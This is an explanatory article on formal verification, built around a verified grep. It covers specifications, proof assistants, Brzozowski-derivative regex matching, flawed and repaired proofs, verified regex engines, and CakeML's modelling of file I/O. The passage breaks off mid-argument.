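# Formally verified grep and what it shows about verifying complex programs

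## What does it mean to prove a program correct?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a stated specification for every permitted input. A specification is an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, traces the idea to 1949, when Alan Turing described how to show that a factorial program was correct. Tools that check such proofs by machine followed in the early 1970s, and researchers have since used them on compilers and operating-system kernels. In *Program Verification in the Presence of I/O*, Férée, Åman Pohjola and colleagues (2018) also used them to prove several everyday Unix commands correct, including the text-search program grep.

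### Grep as a test case

Grep prints the lines of a file that match a pattern. The manual that the free-software project GNU (2023) publishes for its version gives this example:

`grep -i 'hello.*world' menu.h main.c`

The command lists every line in the two files where "hello" comes somewhere before "world". The `.*` stands for any run of characters, and `-i` makes grep ignore capitalization. A pattern like this is a regular expression, which describes a set of strings by combining characters through sequence, choice and repetition. Grep is named after the command `g/re/p`, which printed all lines matching a regular expression in an old Unix line editor.

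Grep is convenient to verify partly because it is small. In the version by Férée and colleagues, the main loop reads each line, applies a matching function to it, and prints it if it matches. Grep's output also depends only on its input, not on network traffic, a clock or a second user, and the specification in this version is a function of the command line and the contents of the file system. The hard part, deciding whether a line matches, also has a mathematical theory that predates the program. The grep on an ordinary computer is more complicated. GNU warns that language settings can change which characters the pattern `[a-d]` matches, and that finite automata, the simple machines used in that theory, cannot in general handle back-references, a feature for matching the same text twice.

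### Specification, implementation and proof

Férée and colleagues begin with something even smaller than grep, a function that takes two lists and returns the longer one. With the lists named a and b, it reads:

`longest a b = if length a ≥ length b then a else b`

This line is the implementation. A specification for it could be that, for all lists a and b, the result is either a or b, and it is at least as long as each of them. Both requirements are necessary. Without the first, a function that concatenated a and b would also satisfy the specification.

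The proof has two cases. If a is at least as long as b, the function returns a, which is one of the two lists and is at least as long as both. If a is shorter than b, the function returns b, which meets the same conditions because it is longer than a. Every pair of lists falls under one of these cases, so the specification holds for every pair.

When the lists have equal length, the code returns a, but the specification also allows b. A programmer who knows only the theorem therefore cannot rely on getting a in a tie. Anyone who needs that behaviour has to add it to the specification and prove that the code satisfies it.

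The argument covers every list because it doesn't depend on any particular one, whereas a test covers only the input that somebody tried. There are 256^10, or about 1.2 × 10^24, different ten-byte files. A machine that ran grep on a billion of them every second would need some 38 million years to test a single pattern on them all. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, make the common point that test cases can typically show the presence of bugs but not their absence. They cite Shellshock, a security hole that went undiscovered in the Bash command shell for 25 years. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created the proof assistant Lean, writes that testing provides confidence while proof provides a guarantee. He also grants that testing is quick, cheap and good at finding bugs, and treats the two as complementary.

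Two cases were enough for `longest`, but programs that loop or call themselves need induction. Sorting is the standard example. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), presents a program that sorts a list by sorting everything after the first element and then inserting that element where it belongs. The chapter includes one test, in which the program puts the first eleven digits of pi in order. The theorem that the output is in ascending order for every list rests on two facts: the empty list is in order, and inserting an element into an ordered list by the program's method leaves the list in order. So the output is in order for lists of one element, therefore for lists of two, and so on for lists of any length.

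### How a machine checks a proof

People make mistakes in proofs as they do in code, and proofs about programs are so long and dull that few readers would catch the mistakes. A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write proofs. A small trusted core, the kernel, checks each step. HOL4, Isabelle, Lean and Rocq are the best-known examples. To prove the theorem about `longest`, a user types it in and the assistant displays it as a goal. The user enters a command, called a tactic, that splits the goal according to which list is longer. The assistant displays two smaller goals, each with its own assumptions, and further tactics prove these by simple arithmetic. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

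A tactic can be a complex search program with bugs, but the design of the proof assistant prevents those bugs from producing false theorems. In HOL4, which Férée and colleagues used for grep, theorems are a separate data type, and only the basic rules of inference can create a value of that type. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot bypass those rules. In Rocq, tactics build a complete proof object, which the kernel then checks. Both systems apply the same checks whether a person or a language model came up with the steps.

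The kernel itself could still contain an error, so its builders keep it short. De Moura gives a few thousand lines as the right size, and Ringer and colleagues describe an experimental minimal checker for proofs about machine code with fewer than 2,700. Another precaution is to write several independent kernels, because a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug in at least one. Lean (2026), the project that develops the Lean proof assistant, lists independent kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself.

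An automated verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, turns annotated code into logical conditions and sends them to a solver, which searches for a proof. The programmer writes the specification next to the code, typically with "requires" lines for conditions on the input and "ensures" lines for conditions on the output. The programmer usually also has to supply hints. A common one is the loop invariant, a condition that holds every time the program goes round a loop. In *Insertion sort (arrays)*, Filliâtre annotates a sorting program for Why3, a similar tool, and finds it harder to verify than faster sorting methods. While the program shifts elements to make room for the one it is inserting, that element is temporarily missing from the array, so the array's contents differ from the original. His invariant is that putting the missing element back would restore the original contents in some order.

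This is far less work than guiding a proof by hand if the solver succeeds, but a solver that fails may report little beyond the fact that it failed. De Moura objects that solver-based proofs often break after an update to the solver or a small change to a specification that doesn't alter its meaning. He has worked on both approaches, since he also wrote Z3, a solver widely used for this purpose, though he has an obvious interest in Lean's success. Férée and colleagues consider Dafny and Why3 impressive, but say they verify programs only at the level of the algorithm.

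### The trusted computing base

Their reservation is that what is proved in logic may not hold for the program that runs. The proof about `longest` is about a function in logic, but a computer runs machine code, which some other program has to produce. Férée and colleagues call the usual assumption that the two correspond a "questionable informal analogy". A function in logic also cannot open a file or print a line, and grep has to do both.

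The trusted computing base is everything that must work as assumed for the proved theorem to be true of the running program. According to Ringer and colleagues, who use Kumar's division of it into categories, Rushby introduced the concept in 1981 for computer security. The base includes mathematical models of real components, such as a model of the processor, which may differ from the actual chip; components that nobody has modeled, often the operating system; and the tools that check the proof. "Trusted" means that a component's failure could make the theorem worthless in practice, so a smaller base is better.

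Proof assistants and automated verifiers differ sharply in what their trusted base includes. With a proof assistant, the base includes the kernel but not the tool that found the proof. With an automated verifier like Dafny, it normally includes both the translation from code to logical conditions and the solver that proves them. These are large programs, and the Lean project calls Dafny's base "vast". For grep, Férée and colleagues kept the compiler out of the base by using one with its own correctness proof, but the base still includes the operating system's file functions and HOL4 itself.

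### Functional correctness and narrower properties

A claim that a program is "verified" is incomplete unless it specifies which property was proved. Functional correctness means that the program's output is always what its specification requires. Many verification projects prove something narrower, often memory safety, which means that the program never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use. A grep that exited immediately without printing anything would be memory-safe but not functionally correct. According to the GNU manual, many regular-expression programs have back-reference bugs that make them return incorrect answers or even crash. A proof that such a program never crashes would not rule out the incorrect answers.

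Narrower properties are popular partly because a tool can have their definitions built in. Memory safety, for example, means much the same thing for a web browser as for grep. For functional correctness, someone has to write a specification for each program.

Functional correctness also doesn't cover everything a user might care about. The *Insertion Sort* chapter estimates how much time and memory its program uses but doesn't prove either estimate. De Moura describes a more worrying case, in which an encryption library passes every test but has a branch that depends on the bits of the secret key. Even if all its outputs were correct, an attacker could learn about the key by timing the program. Ruling this out requires a separate theorem about timing.

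### A proof is only as good as its specification

The theorem that insertion sort's output is always in ascending order doesn't fully specify sorting. Software Foundations defines "sorted" in three clauses: the empty list is sorted; any list of one element is sorted; and a longer list is sorted if its first element is no greater than its second and the rest of the list is sorted. By the first clause, a program that discards its input and always returns the empty list meets the specification. A proof assistant would correctly accept the one-line proof that it does.

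The fix is to also require that the output be a permutation of the input, with the same elements, each occurring the same number of times. The textbook's definition of a correct sorting algorithm has both conditions, and the verified sort command of Férée and colleagues comes with a proof of both. For lists without repeated elements, *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) explains permutation by the rule that whatever occurs in one list occurs in the other. That rule is too weak if the input may contain repeats, because it would allow a program to turn 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3.

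Specialists make this sort of mistake as well as beginners. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) reports faulty specifications in a published collection of verified Dafny programs. One, for a program that checks whether an array is sorted, required the answer "yes" for every sorted array but did not require "no" for the rest, so a program that always answered "yes" would have passed. Another did not constrain the length of the output array. Bursuc and colleagues assembled thousands of specifications to test how well language models write verified code. They inspected a random sample of the translated ones and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy.

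A specification can also be too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives the example of finding the first position of a value in a sorted array, or returning −1 if the value is absent. If the specification permits only strictly increasing arrays, it excludes valid inputs with repeated values, and the theorem gives no assurance about those inputs. If it doesn't allow −1 as an answer, it rejects correct programs. A specification that accepts any position where the value occurs, not only the first, is too weak and accepts incorrect programs.

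No proof can show that a specification captures what its author wanted, because the author's wishes are not a mathematical object, but there are other ways to gain confidence in it. Ringer and colleagues suggest trying the definition on examples with known answers. For instance, "aaab" should match the pattern `a*b` (any number of a's, then a b), and "ab" should not match `b*`. The *Insertion Sort* chapter gives a second definition of "sorted", which compares elements at any two positions instead of neighbours, and includes an exercise to prove that the two definitions agree. De Moura recommends writing a slow program that is obviously correct and using it as the specification for a fast one. A specification for grep is unusually easy to check, because "this string matches this regular expression" already has a standard mathematical definition, which is short enough to read in full.

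## How is a regular-expression matcher proved correct?

The textbook definition of regular expressions has six forms and gives the set of strings that each one describes:

- `∅` describes no strings at all.
- `ε` describes only the empty string, which has no characters.
- A character such as `a` describes only the one-character string "a".
- `r|s`, a choice, describes every string that r describes and every string that s describes.
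- `rs`, a sequence, describes every string that consists of a string from r followed by a string from s.
- `r*`, a repetition, describes every string that consists of zero or more strings from r, one after another.

Here r and s stand for any regular expressions, so the forms can be nested, as in `a*b`, a sequence whose first part is a repetition. Many of grep's other notations abbreviate these six forms. For instance, `[a-d]` usually means `a|b|c|d`, and the dot is a choice among all characters. Users don't type `∅` into grep, but the matching algorithm below needs it to represent an expression that can no longer match anything.

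L(r) denotes the set of strings that the regular expression r describes. A matcher is correct if, for every expression r and every string s, it returns true exactly when s belongs to L(r). The definition of L is not itself a matcher, because L(`a*`) is infinite, so no program can list all its strings and check whether s is among them.

### Matching one character at a time

In 1964 Janusz Brzozowski published a matching algorithm that consists of little more than two recursive functions. The function `nullable` determines whether an expression accepts the empty string:

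```
nullable ∅      = false
nullable ε      = true
nullable a      = false      (for any character a)
nullable (r|s)  = nullable r or nullable s
nullable (rs)   = nullable r and nullable s
nullable (r*)   = true
```

The function `deriv` computes the derivative of an expression by a character c, which is an expression for what may follow c in a match. If an expression describes "cat", "cow" and "dog", its derivative by c describes "at" and "ow". The rules are:

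```
deriv c ∅      = ∅
deriv c ε      = ∅
deriv c a      = ε                            if a = c
               = ∅                            otherwise
deriv c (r|s)  = (deriv c r) | (deriv c s)
deriv c (rs)   = (deriv c r)s | (deriv c s)   if nullable r
               = (deriv c r)s                 otherwise
deriv c (r*)   = (deriv c r)r*
```

In a match for the sequence `rs`, the character c normally begins the part matched by r, so the function takes the derivative of r and leaves s for later. But if r accepts the empty string, c may instead begin the part matched by s, so the function adds the derivative of s as an alternative. In a repetition of r, c begins one copy of r, and any number of further copies may follow.

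To match a string, the algorithm takes the derivative by the first character, then the derivative of the result by the next character, and so on. When no characters remain, it applies `nullable` to the final expression. With the pattern `a*b` and the string "aab", the steps are:

```
deriv a (a*b)  =  (εa*)b | ∅   which simplifies to   a*b
deriv a (a*b)  =  (εa*)b | ∅   which simplifies to   a*b
deriv b (a*b)  =  (∅a*)b | ε   which simplifies to   ε
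nullable ε     =  true
```

After an a, the remaining pattern is still `a*b`, because any number of a's may come before the b. After the b, only the empty string may follow, and the string "aab" ends there, so it matches.

The string "aba" starts the same way. The first a leaves `a*b` and the b leaves `ε`. The third character is a, and the derivative of `ε` by a is `∅`. Since `nullable ∅` is false, the algorithm rejects "aba".

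The simplifications replace `εr` by r, `r|∅` by r, and `∅r` by `∅`. Each needs a short proof that the original and its replacement describe the same strings. The algorithm gives the right answer without them, but its expressions then tend to grow with every character it reads.

### The theorem and its proof

The correctness theorem is that, for every expression r and every string s, the algorithm returns "yes" exactly when s belongs to L(r). Its proof needs one lemma about each function. The nullable lemma is that `nullable r` is true exactly when L(r) contains the empty string. The derivative lemma is that L(`deriv c r`) contains a string t exactly when L(r) contains ct, which is c followed by t.

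Both lemmas follow by induction on the structure of the expression. Each proof checks `∅`, `ε` and single characters directly, then shows that the lemma holds for a choice, sequence or repetition if it holds for the smaller expressions inside.

The sequence case of the derivative lemma shows where the rule comes from. Suppose `rs` describes ct. The string ct divides into a part from L(r) followed by a part from L(s). If the part from L(r) isn't empty, it begins with c. Because the lemma holds for r, `deriv c r` describes the rest of that part, so `(deriv c r)s` describes t. If the part from L(r) is empty, then r is nullable and s describes all of ct, so `deriv c s` describes t. The same steps in reverse show that `rs` describes ct whenever the derivative describes t.

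The proof for repetition must also handle empty strings. If `r*` describes ct, then ct is a concatenation of strings from L(r), some of which may be empty. Deleting the empty ones doesn't change the text, and the first remaining string must begin with c. The rest of the argument is the same as for a sequence.

The theorem follows by induction on the string. For the empty string, the algorithm applies `nullable`, and the nullable lemma gives the result. For a string ct, the algorithm computes `deriv c r` and matches t against it. Since t is shorter than ct, by the induction hypothesis the answer is "yes" exactly when `deriv c r` describes t. By the derivative lemma, that is exactly when r describes ct.

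The induction hypothesis has to cover every expression, not only r, because the expression changes with each character. Someone who fixes r at the start of the proof will get stuck at this step. The rest of the proof is routine, and researchers have checked versions of it in HOL4, Isabelle and Rocq. A recent Lean version is in *regex-deriv-lean*, a collection that also has proofs for the simplification rules.

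Ringer and colleagues also use regular-expression matching as their introductory example, but with a different algorithm. Some of its steps rearrange the expression without consuming a character, so its termination needs a separate proof. The derivative algorithm takes one step per character and stops at the end of the string. Ringer and colleagues also specify matching with seven inference rules of their own instead of with sets. To guard against a mistake in those rules, they connect their matcher to an existing Rocq library about regular languages, which has an independent definition.

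### From whole strings to parts of a line

The theorem is about matching whole strings, but grep prints a line if any part of it matches. The same algorithm can do this if it is given `.*r.*` instead of r. The longer expression matches exactly the lines that contain a match for r, because the first `.*` matches whatever comes before it and the last `.*` matches whatever comes after. For example, the algorithm rejects "aba" for `a*b` but accepts it for `.*a*b.*`, since "aba" contains "ab". The theorem holds for every expression, so it already covers the longer one. In grep, `^` and `$` tie a pattern to the start or end of the line, and a program can handle them at the ends of a pattern by leaving out the first or last `.*`.

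A program that must also report where the match is has to find where it starts. Barrière, Deng and Pit-Claudel (2026) explain in *Formal Verification for JavaScript Regular Expressions* that the matcher in the JavaScript standard tries each starting position in turn. Some engines instead put a "lazy" `.*`, which matches as few characters as possible, in front of the pattern, so that they find the match that starts furthest to the left.

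### Where practical patterns outgrow the textbook

Regular-expression engines in programming languages usually return the matched text as well as whether the pattern matched. Parentheses in a pattern form a capture group, and the engine also reports which part of the string each group matched. De Santo, Barrière and Pit-Claudel (2024), in *A Coq Mechanization of JavaScript Regular Expression Semantics*, give the example of `a(b*)c` on the string "abbcd", where the engine should report "abbc" for the whole pattern and "bb" for the group.

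An engine that returns text needs a rule for choosing among several matches. On the string "ab", the pattern `a|ab` could match "a" or "ab". JavaScript returns "a", because the left alternative has priority. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, requires the longest of the matches that start furthest to the left, which is "ab". A line that contains a match under one rule also contains one under the other, so the choice makes no difference to a grep that prints whole lines, like the one by Férée and colleagues. It would matter for GNU grep's `-o` option, which prints only the matching text.

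Lookarounds place a condition on the neighbouring text without including that text in the match. The pattern `a(?=b)` matches an "a" only if a "b" comes next, and the match is just the "a". In *Lean Formalization of Extended Regular Expression Matching with Lookarounds*, Zhuchko, Veanes and Ebner (2024) verified a derivative-based algorithm that supports lookarounds as well as the intersection and complement of patterns. Its design mirrors an extension of an engine in Microsoft's .NET platform. In *Verified and Efficient Matching of Regular Expressions with Lookaround*, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025) used Rocq to verify a matcher with lookarounds and proved a theorem about the leftmost-longest match.

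Back-references depart further from textbook regular expressions. The pattern `(.+)\1` describes every string that consists of some text twice in a row, such as "papa". No regular expression in the textbook sense describes exactly these strings. To check the second half, a matcher has to store the whole first half, which can be any length. The derivative method can distinguish only finitely many situations, because a regular expression has only finitely many derivatives once a program simplifies them and removes duplicates.

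De Santo and colleagues point out that back-references also make matching NP-hard, whereas ordinary matching takes time proportional to the length of the string. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for a large family of search problems, such as colouring a graph with three colours, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. A matcher with back-references can still be proved correct, but as far as anyone knows, it will be extremely slow on some patterns.

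### A flawed proof of a correct algorithm

The longest-match rule led to an error in a published proof. In 2014 Martin Sulzmann and Kenny Lu extended Brzozowski's algorithm to report how a string matches according to the POSIX rule. The extended algorithm still takes derivatives from left to right, but then works backwards through the string, putting each character back and recording which part of the expression matched it. In a pencil-and-paper proof, Sulzmann and Lu defined an order of preference among the possible matches and argued that the algorithm always returns the most preferred one.

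Fahad Ausaf and Christian Urban tried to check this proof in Isabelle and could not establish that the order was transitive, which means that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. Without a restriction on which matches it compares, the order isn't transitive. One counterexample uses the pattern `a|((a|a)(a|ε))`, which can match the beginning of "aa" in these ways, among others:

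- A matches "a" with the first alternative.
- B matches "a" with the second alternative, using the left `a` in `(a|a)` and then nothing.
- C matches "aa" with the second alternative, using the right `a` in `(a|a)` and then another `a`.

The order ranks A above B because they have the same length and A is further left. It ranks B above C because B uses the left `a` where C uses the right one. But it ranks C above A because C is longer, so none of the three is the best choice.

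Sulzmann and Lu avoided such examples by comparing only matches of the same length. That restriction makes the claim plausible, but it breaks the induction. The pattern `(a|ab)(b|ε)` can match "ab" as "a" followed by "b", or as "ab" followed by nothing. The two matches have the same total length, but their first parts differ in length. The induction hypothesis covers only matches of equal length, so it can't be applied to the parts. Ausaf and Urban found this gap in several places. They think the restricted order is probably transitive, but they could not prove it and eventually gave up on repairing the proof.

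The algorithm itself was correct. Ausaf and Urban wrote a new specification, a set of rules that defines the POSIX match directly, and proved that a string has at most one such match for a given expression. They proved that the algorithm finds this match whenever the string matches. To check the specification, they proved it equivalent to an earlier definition by Okui and Suzuki that uses a different technique. When they told Sulzmann about one of the flaws, he called it a great example of how machine-checked proofs help find faulty reasoning.

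Their theorem places no limit on running time. When Ausaf and Urban translated the algorithm into Scala and tried `(a*)*b` on strings of only a's, it ran out of memory on strings longer than 21 characters because the unsimplified derivatives became very large. It did worse than the matchers in Java 8 and Python, which they had criticized for needing about 30 seconds on 28 a's. Simplifying the derivatives helps, but a record of how a simplified expression matched doesn't fit the original expression, so the algorithm has to repair the record afterwards.

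### Longest-match lexing in linear time

The longest-match rule is also standard in lexers, the programs that divide source code into tokens such as names, numbers and symbols. In *Formally Verified Linear-Time Invertible Lexing*, Chassot and Kunčak (2025) present ZipLex, a derivative-based lexer that they verified with Stainless, an automated verifier for Scala. They proved that its matcher agrees with the standard definition for every expression and every string. They also proved that each token is the longest one any rule allows at that point, and that the earlier rule takes precedence in a tie.

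Another theorem is that printing the tokens reproduces the original text. For this to hold, the user has to show that converting a token's text into a value, such as a number, loses no information. A user who can't show this can store the text alongside the value.

In the opposite direction, printing tokens and then reading them back doesn't always return the same tokens. In the Scala-like line `val x_ = 1`, a formatting tool might remove the spaces around the equals sign. The lexer would then read `x_=` as one name, because that is the longest match. ZipLex checks each pair of neighbouring tokens, and a pair passes if no rule can match any text that begins with the first token plus the first character of the second. Chassot and Kunčak proved that if every pair passes, reading the printed text returns the original tokens. The check is stricter than necessary, but a program that joins two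 checked sequences only has to test the pair where they meet.

ZipLex is fast because it stores intermediate results in a hash table, which Chassot and Kunčak also verified. In their experiments, its running time grew linearly with input length, even on inputs where conventional lexers take quadratic time. It was about a hundred times faster than Verbatim++, an earlier verified lexer. ZipLex supports only the six textbook forms of regular expression, without capture groups, lookarounds or back-references.

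### Verified engines that return matches

The Lean library lean-regex provides a verified engine that supports capture groups. The library has two matching engines, a backtracker and a virtual machine, and uses the virtual machine by default. The backtracker tries one alternative at a time and returns to the last choice when one fails. The virtual machine follows all the alternatives in parallel.

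Yulu Pan, the library's author, describes the proof in *Verifying a real-world regex implementation* (2025). The library first translates the expression into a nondeterministic finite automaton, a network of states in which one character may lead to several next states. One part of the proof shows that the automaton has a path through the string exactly when the expression matches, and the other shows that the search finds a path exactly when one exists. Together they establish that any match the engine reports is real, and that there is no match if it reports none. A further theorem shows that the capture groups identify the right substrings.

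Pan's proof leaves out several things:

- **Parsing and preprocessing.** As of October 2025, Pan had proved only that the steps before matching terminate, and there had already been a bug in one of them.
- **The choice of match.** On "foobar", the pattern `foo|foobar` should return "foo" under the rule that the library intends to follow. The theorem would also allow "foobar".
- **Speed.** The virtual machine should run in linear time, but Pan hasn't proved it. He measured the library as more than 3,000 times slower than the most heavily optimized engines, and at least 7 to 10 times slower than the same algorithm in the language Rust.

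Pan finds the missing priority rule difficult even to state. One example is matching `(^|a)*` against "aaa", where `^` matches the start of the string without using up a character. An engine that always took the left alternative would match `^` forever. Popular engines match it once and stop, and a specification has to describe that behaviour exactly.

A different Lean library with a similar name, *Lean 4 Regex*, supports a wider range of pattern syntax but has weaker guarantees. Its proofs show, among other things, that compiling a pattern throws no exceptions, that every transition in the automaton leads to a valid state, and that the matcher always terminates. These three properties don't guarantee correct matches, because a matcher that never found anything could also satisfy them.

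### Specifying JavaScript's patterns

JavaScript has an official standard that settles such questions, but it is written as pseudocode for a backtracking algorithm. De Santo and colleagues translated more than 33 pages of it into Rocq, line by line, with the English text next to the code so that readers can compare them. The translation covers capture groups, lookarounds and back-references.

The translation is mainly a specification, so its agreement with the standard matters most. De Santo and colleagues arranged it for easy comparison with the standard and turned it into a working engine that passes the relevant official conformance tests. They also proved that matching always terminates and that none of the standard's internal assertions can fail. They did not cover parsing, which they left to an existing library.

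With an exact definition, researchers could show that some textbook laws don't hold in JavaScript. The Systems and Formalisms Lab (2024) at the Swiss university EPFL gives the example of the law that `r?` means the same as `r|ε`. JavaScript doesn't allow an optional repetition to match the empty string, so with `(ε)?` the engine skips the group and leaves it undefined. With `(ε)|ε`, it takes the left alternative and the group captures an empty string. An optimizer that replaced one pattern with the other could change what a program does.

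The line-by-line translation is easy to compare with the standard but awkward to use in proofs, so Barrière and colleagues wrote a second specification with 21 rules and proved it equivalent to the translation. It assigns each pattern and string a tree of all the choices a backtracking matcher could make, in order of priority. For the pattern `(?:a|a(b)|a)bc` on "abbc", where `?:` marks parentheses that don't capture, the tree has three branches. The first matches "ab" and fails because the next character isn't a "c". The second captures a "b" and then matches the rest of the string. The third fails like the first, and the tree includes it even though a real backtracking matcher would stop after the second. The correct result is always the leftmost successful branch.

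Using this specification, Barrière and colleagues proved that PikeVM, an algorithm in many real engines, returns the match with the highest priority. PikeVM follows alternatives in parallel, much like lean-regex's virtual machine, but lean-regex still lacks a theorem of this kind. The specification includes back-references, but PikeVM runs in linear time, so it can't support them in general unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. Barrière and colleagues also tested rewriting rules from regexp-tree, a tool that optimizes JavaScript patterns, and found that some change a pattern's meaning.

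### A dialect that stays close to the textbook

Another way to handle these complications is to leave out the features that cause them. RFC 9485, an internet standard from 2023, defines a dialect called I-Regexp that should work the same way in most programming languages. It has no capture groups, lookarounds or back-references, and matching only determines whether a whole string fits the expression. The meaning of an expression is therefore a set of strings, as in the textbook.

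The standard includes instructions for translating these patterns into other dialects. For JavaScript, a program replaces each dot with an expression for any character except a line break, and puts `^` and `$` around the pattern because JavaScript would otherwise search for a match anywhere in the string. The Systems and Formalisms Lab's *Mechanized semantics for RFC 9485 interoperable regular expressions* proves in Rocq that a valid pattern matches a string exactly when its JavaScript translation does. One theorem uses the tree specification and a second uses the line-by-line translation of the standard. Both theorems assume that JavaScript's multiline option is off, since `^` and `$` would otherwise also match at line breaks inside the string.

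The lab proved a more general lemma that omits the anchors and allows further matching after the pattern, then derived the theorem from it. A direct induction fails here too. For a sequence `rs`, the induction hypothesis would have to apply to `r` alone, but the translation of `r` alone ends in `$`, which requires the string to end where `r`'s part ends, before `s` has matched anything.

The proof starts from parsed patterns and assumes that the Rocq versions of both standards are accurate. The lab has not yet verified the RFC's translations for other dialects, such as those used by Ruby and Google's RE2 library.

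## How does the proof reach the grep program that runs?

The correctness theorem for a derivative matcher is about a mathematical function, which cannot run on a processor or open a file. Férée and colleagues turned such a function into a working grep with CakeML, a programming language with its own verified compiler. CakeML covers much of Standard ML, an older language whose programs consist mainly of functions. CakeML's developers have also defined in HOL4 exactly what a CakeML program does when it runs, so HOL4 can check theorems about the matcher, the source code and the machine code, and combine them into one theorem.

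The grep has two parts, a matcher and a wrapper. The matcher begins as a function in HOL4 and decides whether a line fits the pattern. The wrapper is CakeML code from the start. It reads the command line and the files, calls the matcher on each line and prints the lines that fit.

### The matcher as a function in HOL4

Férée and colleagues took the matcher from an earlier HOL4 formalization by Konrad Slind, which uses Brzozowski's derivatives. The formalization contains a function that builds a matcher from a regular expression r. It separately defines `regexp_lang`, the set of strings that r describes, written L(r) in the previous section.

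Proofs are easier to write about HOL4 functions than about source code. As with `longest`, each definition is an equation, so a proof can replace either side with the other wherever it occurs. The functions use HOL4's own numbers and lists, so the theorems in its library apply directly. A proof about source code would have to apply the rules of the programming language at every step. Férée and colleagues therefore prove as much as they can about functions in HOL4, then transfer the results to code.

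### Translation into CakeML

The transfer is the job of a translator. Given a function in HOL4, it writes a CakeML function and proves that the two compute the same results. Kumar, Norrish and colleagues (2017), in *CakeML*, a talk about the project, use the length of a list as an example. In HOL4 the definition is:

```
length []      = 0
length (h::t)  = 1 + length t
```

Here `h::t` is a list whose first element is h and whose remaining elements form the list t. The CakeML version is:

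```
fun length []     = 0
  | length (h::t) = 1 + length t
```

The HOL4 and CakeML versions look alike, but the first is a pair of equations and the second is code that a computer executes. A running CakeML program stores numbers and lists as data in memory, so the translator's theorem has to relate that data to the mathematical numbers and lists it represents. The theorem is that if the CakeML function receives the representation of a list, it returns the representation of that list's length.

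Most proof assistants can extract a function, which means printing it as source code in an ordinary programming language. Users then have to trust the printing program, because no theorem connects what they proved with what the printed code does. The CakeML translator constructs a proof of that connection on every run, and HOL4's kernel checks it. A bug in the translator, like a bug in a tactic, could make the proof fail but could not produce a false theorem. Férée and colleagues describe CakeML as the first toolchain to offer this for code that runs outside the logic. For grep, the translator produced the code that parses the pattern and builds the matcher.

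### Proving the code that reads and prints

HOL4 functions only compute values from other values, so the part of grep that reads files and prints lines needs a different method. Its main loop, with the names changed and the printing slightly simplified, is:

```
fun printMatches matches name file =
  case inputLine file of
    NONE      => ()
  | SOME line =>
      (if matches line then print (name ^ ":" ^ line) else ();
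       printMatches matches name file)
```

The function `inputLine` returns the next unread line, or `NONE` at the end of the file. If the matcher accepts the line, the program prints the file's name, a colon and the line. Then the function calls itself to process the rest of the file.

Férée and colleagues verify such code with a program logic, a system for proving that if a precondition holds before the code runs, then the code terminates and a postcondition holds afterwards. For the library function `print`, the precondition is that the files and streams are in some given state. The postcondition is that they are in the same state, except that the printed string has been added to the end of the standard output, the stream that normally appears on the user's screen.

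The logic turns a piece of code into a formula, called its characteristic formula. For an if-statement, the formula requires each branch to reach the postcondition whenever it runs. For two commands in sequence, it requires an intermediate condition that holds after the first command and is enough for the second to reach the postcondition. The user then proves the formula with tactics, like any other theorem in HOL4.

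A soundness theorem justifies the method. If the characteristic formula holds for a precondition and a postcondition, then code started in any state that satisfies the precondition runs successfully and ends in a state that satisfies the postcondition. According to Kumar and colleagues, Arthur Charguéraud developed the method for the language Caml and proved most of its soundness on paper. The CakeML version adds support for input and output, and HOL4 has checked its soundness against the definition of CakeML.

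The logic also treats parts of the program's environment, such as the command line and the file system, separately. The specification of `print` mentions only the file system, so a proof about code that prints needs no extra steps to show that the command line stays the same.

A proof about the main loop can use induction on the number of unread lines. The loop must end because every file in the model is finite and each call uses up one line. By the theorem for a single file, the text on standard output is exactly the lines that the matcher accepts, each preceded by the file's name and a colon. The theorem holds for any matcher that gives an answer for every string, not only Slind's.

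### A file system that may write less than asked

CakeML has no built-in commands for files. Programs instead call short C functions that pass their requests to the operating system. The proof does not cover these functions, so Férée and colleagues model their effects in HOL4. For each kind of call, the model has a function that takes the current state of the file system and the bytes the program sends, and returns the new state and the bytes the program receives.

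The state of the file system consists of four lists:

- the contents of each file and stream
- the name of each file
- the open files, each with a number called a file descriptor and the current position in the file
- a sequence of whole numbers that limits how much each read or write can transfer

The last list is there because the operating system's `write` function can unpredictably write fewer characters than the program asked for, or none, for example when a signal interrupts it. In the model, each call to `write` takes the next number from the list as the maximum number of characters it can write.

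Suppose a program tries to write n characters to a file at position p. The model looks up the file and sets k to the smaller of n and the next number in the list. The new contents are the first p characters of the old contents, then the first k of the new characters, then any old contents from position p + k onwards. The position moves forward by k, and the call returns k, the number of characters written.

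If a program wants to print "abcdef" and the list begins 4, 0, 3, it needs three calls:

| Call | Still to write | Limit | Characters written | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abcdef | 4 | 4 | abcd |
| 2 | ef | 0 | 0 | abcd |
| 3 | ef | 3 | 2 | abcdef |

A program that called `write` once and assumed success would print only "abcd". Extensive testing could miss this bug, because on an idle machine `write` may process every short request in full. The proof rules it out, because the theorem has to hold for every list of limits that satisfies one condition, including lists with many small numbers.

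The C function behind this call does little more than unpack the request, call the standard `write` and pack up the result. It receives an eight-byte file descriptor, a two-byte character count and a starting point within the data, which lets a program retry with the remaining characters without copying them first. Férée and colleagues kept these functions short because readers have to judge by inspection whether the code matches the model.

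### Why writing must eventually make progress

CakeML's library hides the partial writes in stages. One function repeats the call until the system has written at least one character. A second function calls the first until all the characters are written, and `print` is built on the second.

This doesn't work for some lists of limits. If the list is an endless series of zeros, no call ever writes anything, and the library function repeats the call forever. The specification of `print` would then be false, because it includes termination.

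Férée and colleagues assume that the list is infinite and that, from every point in it, a nonzero number eventually comes up. The list must be infinite because every read or write removes a number from it, and in the model a write fails if none is left. One nonzero number somewhere in the list would not be enough, because with the list 4, 0, 0, 0, … the program in the example would write "abcd" and then never finish.

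The proof that the library function terminates needs its own kind of induction, since an infinite list has no length to count down. Two facts have to hold:

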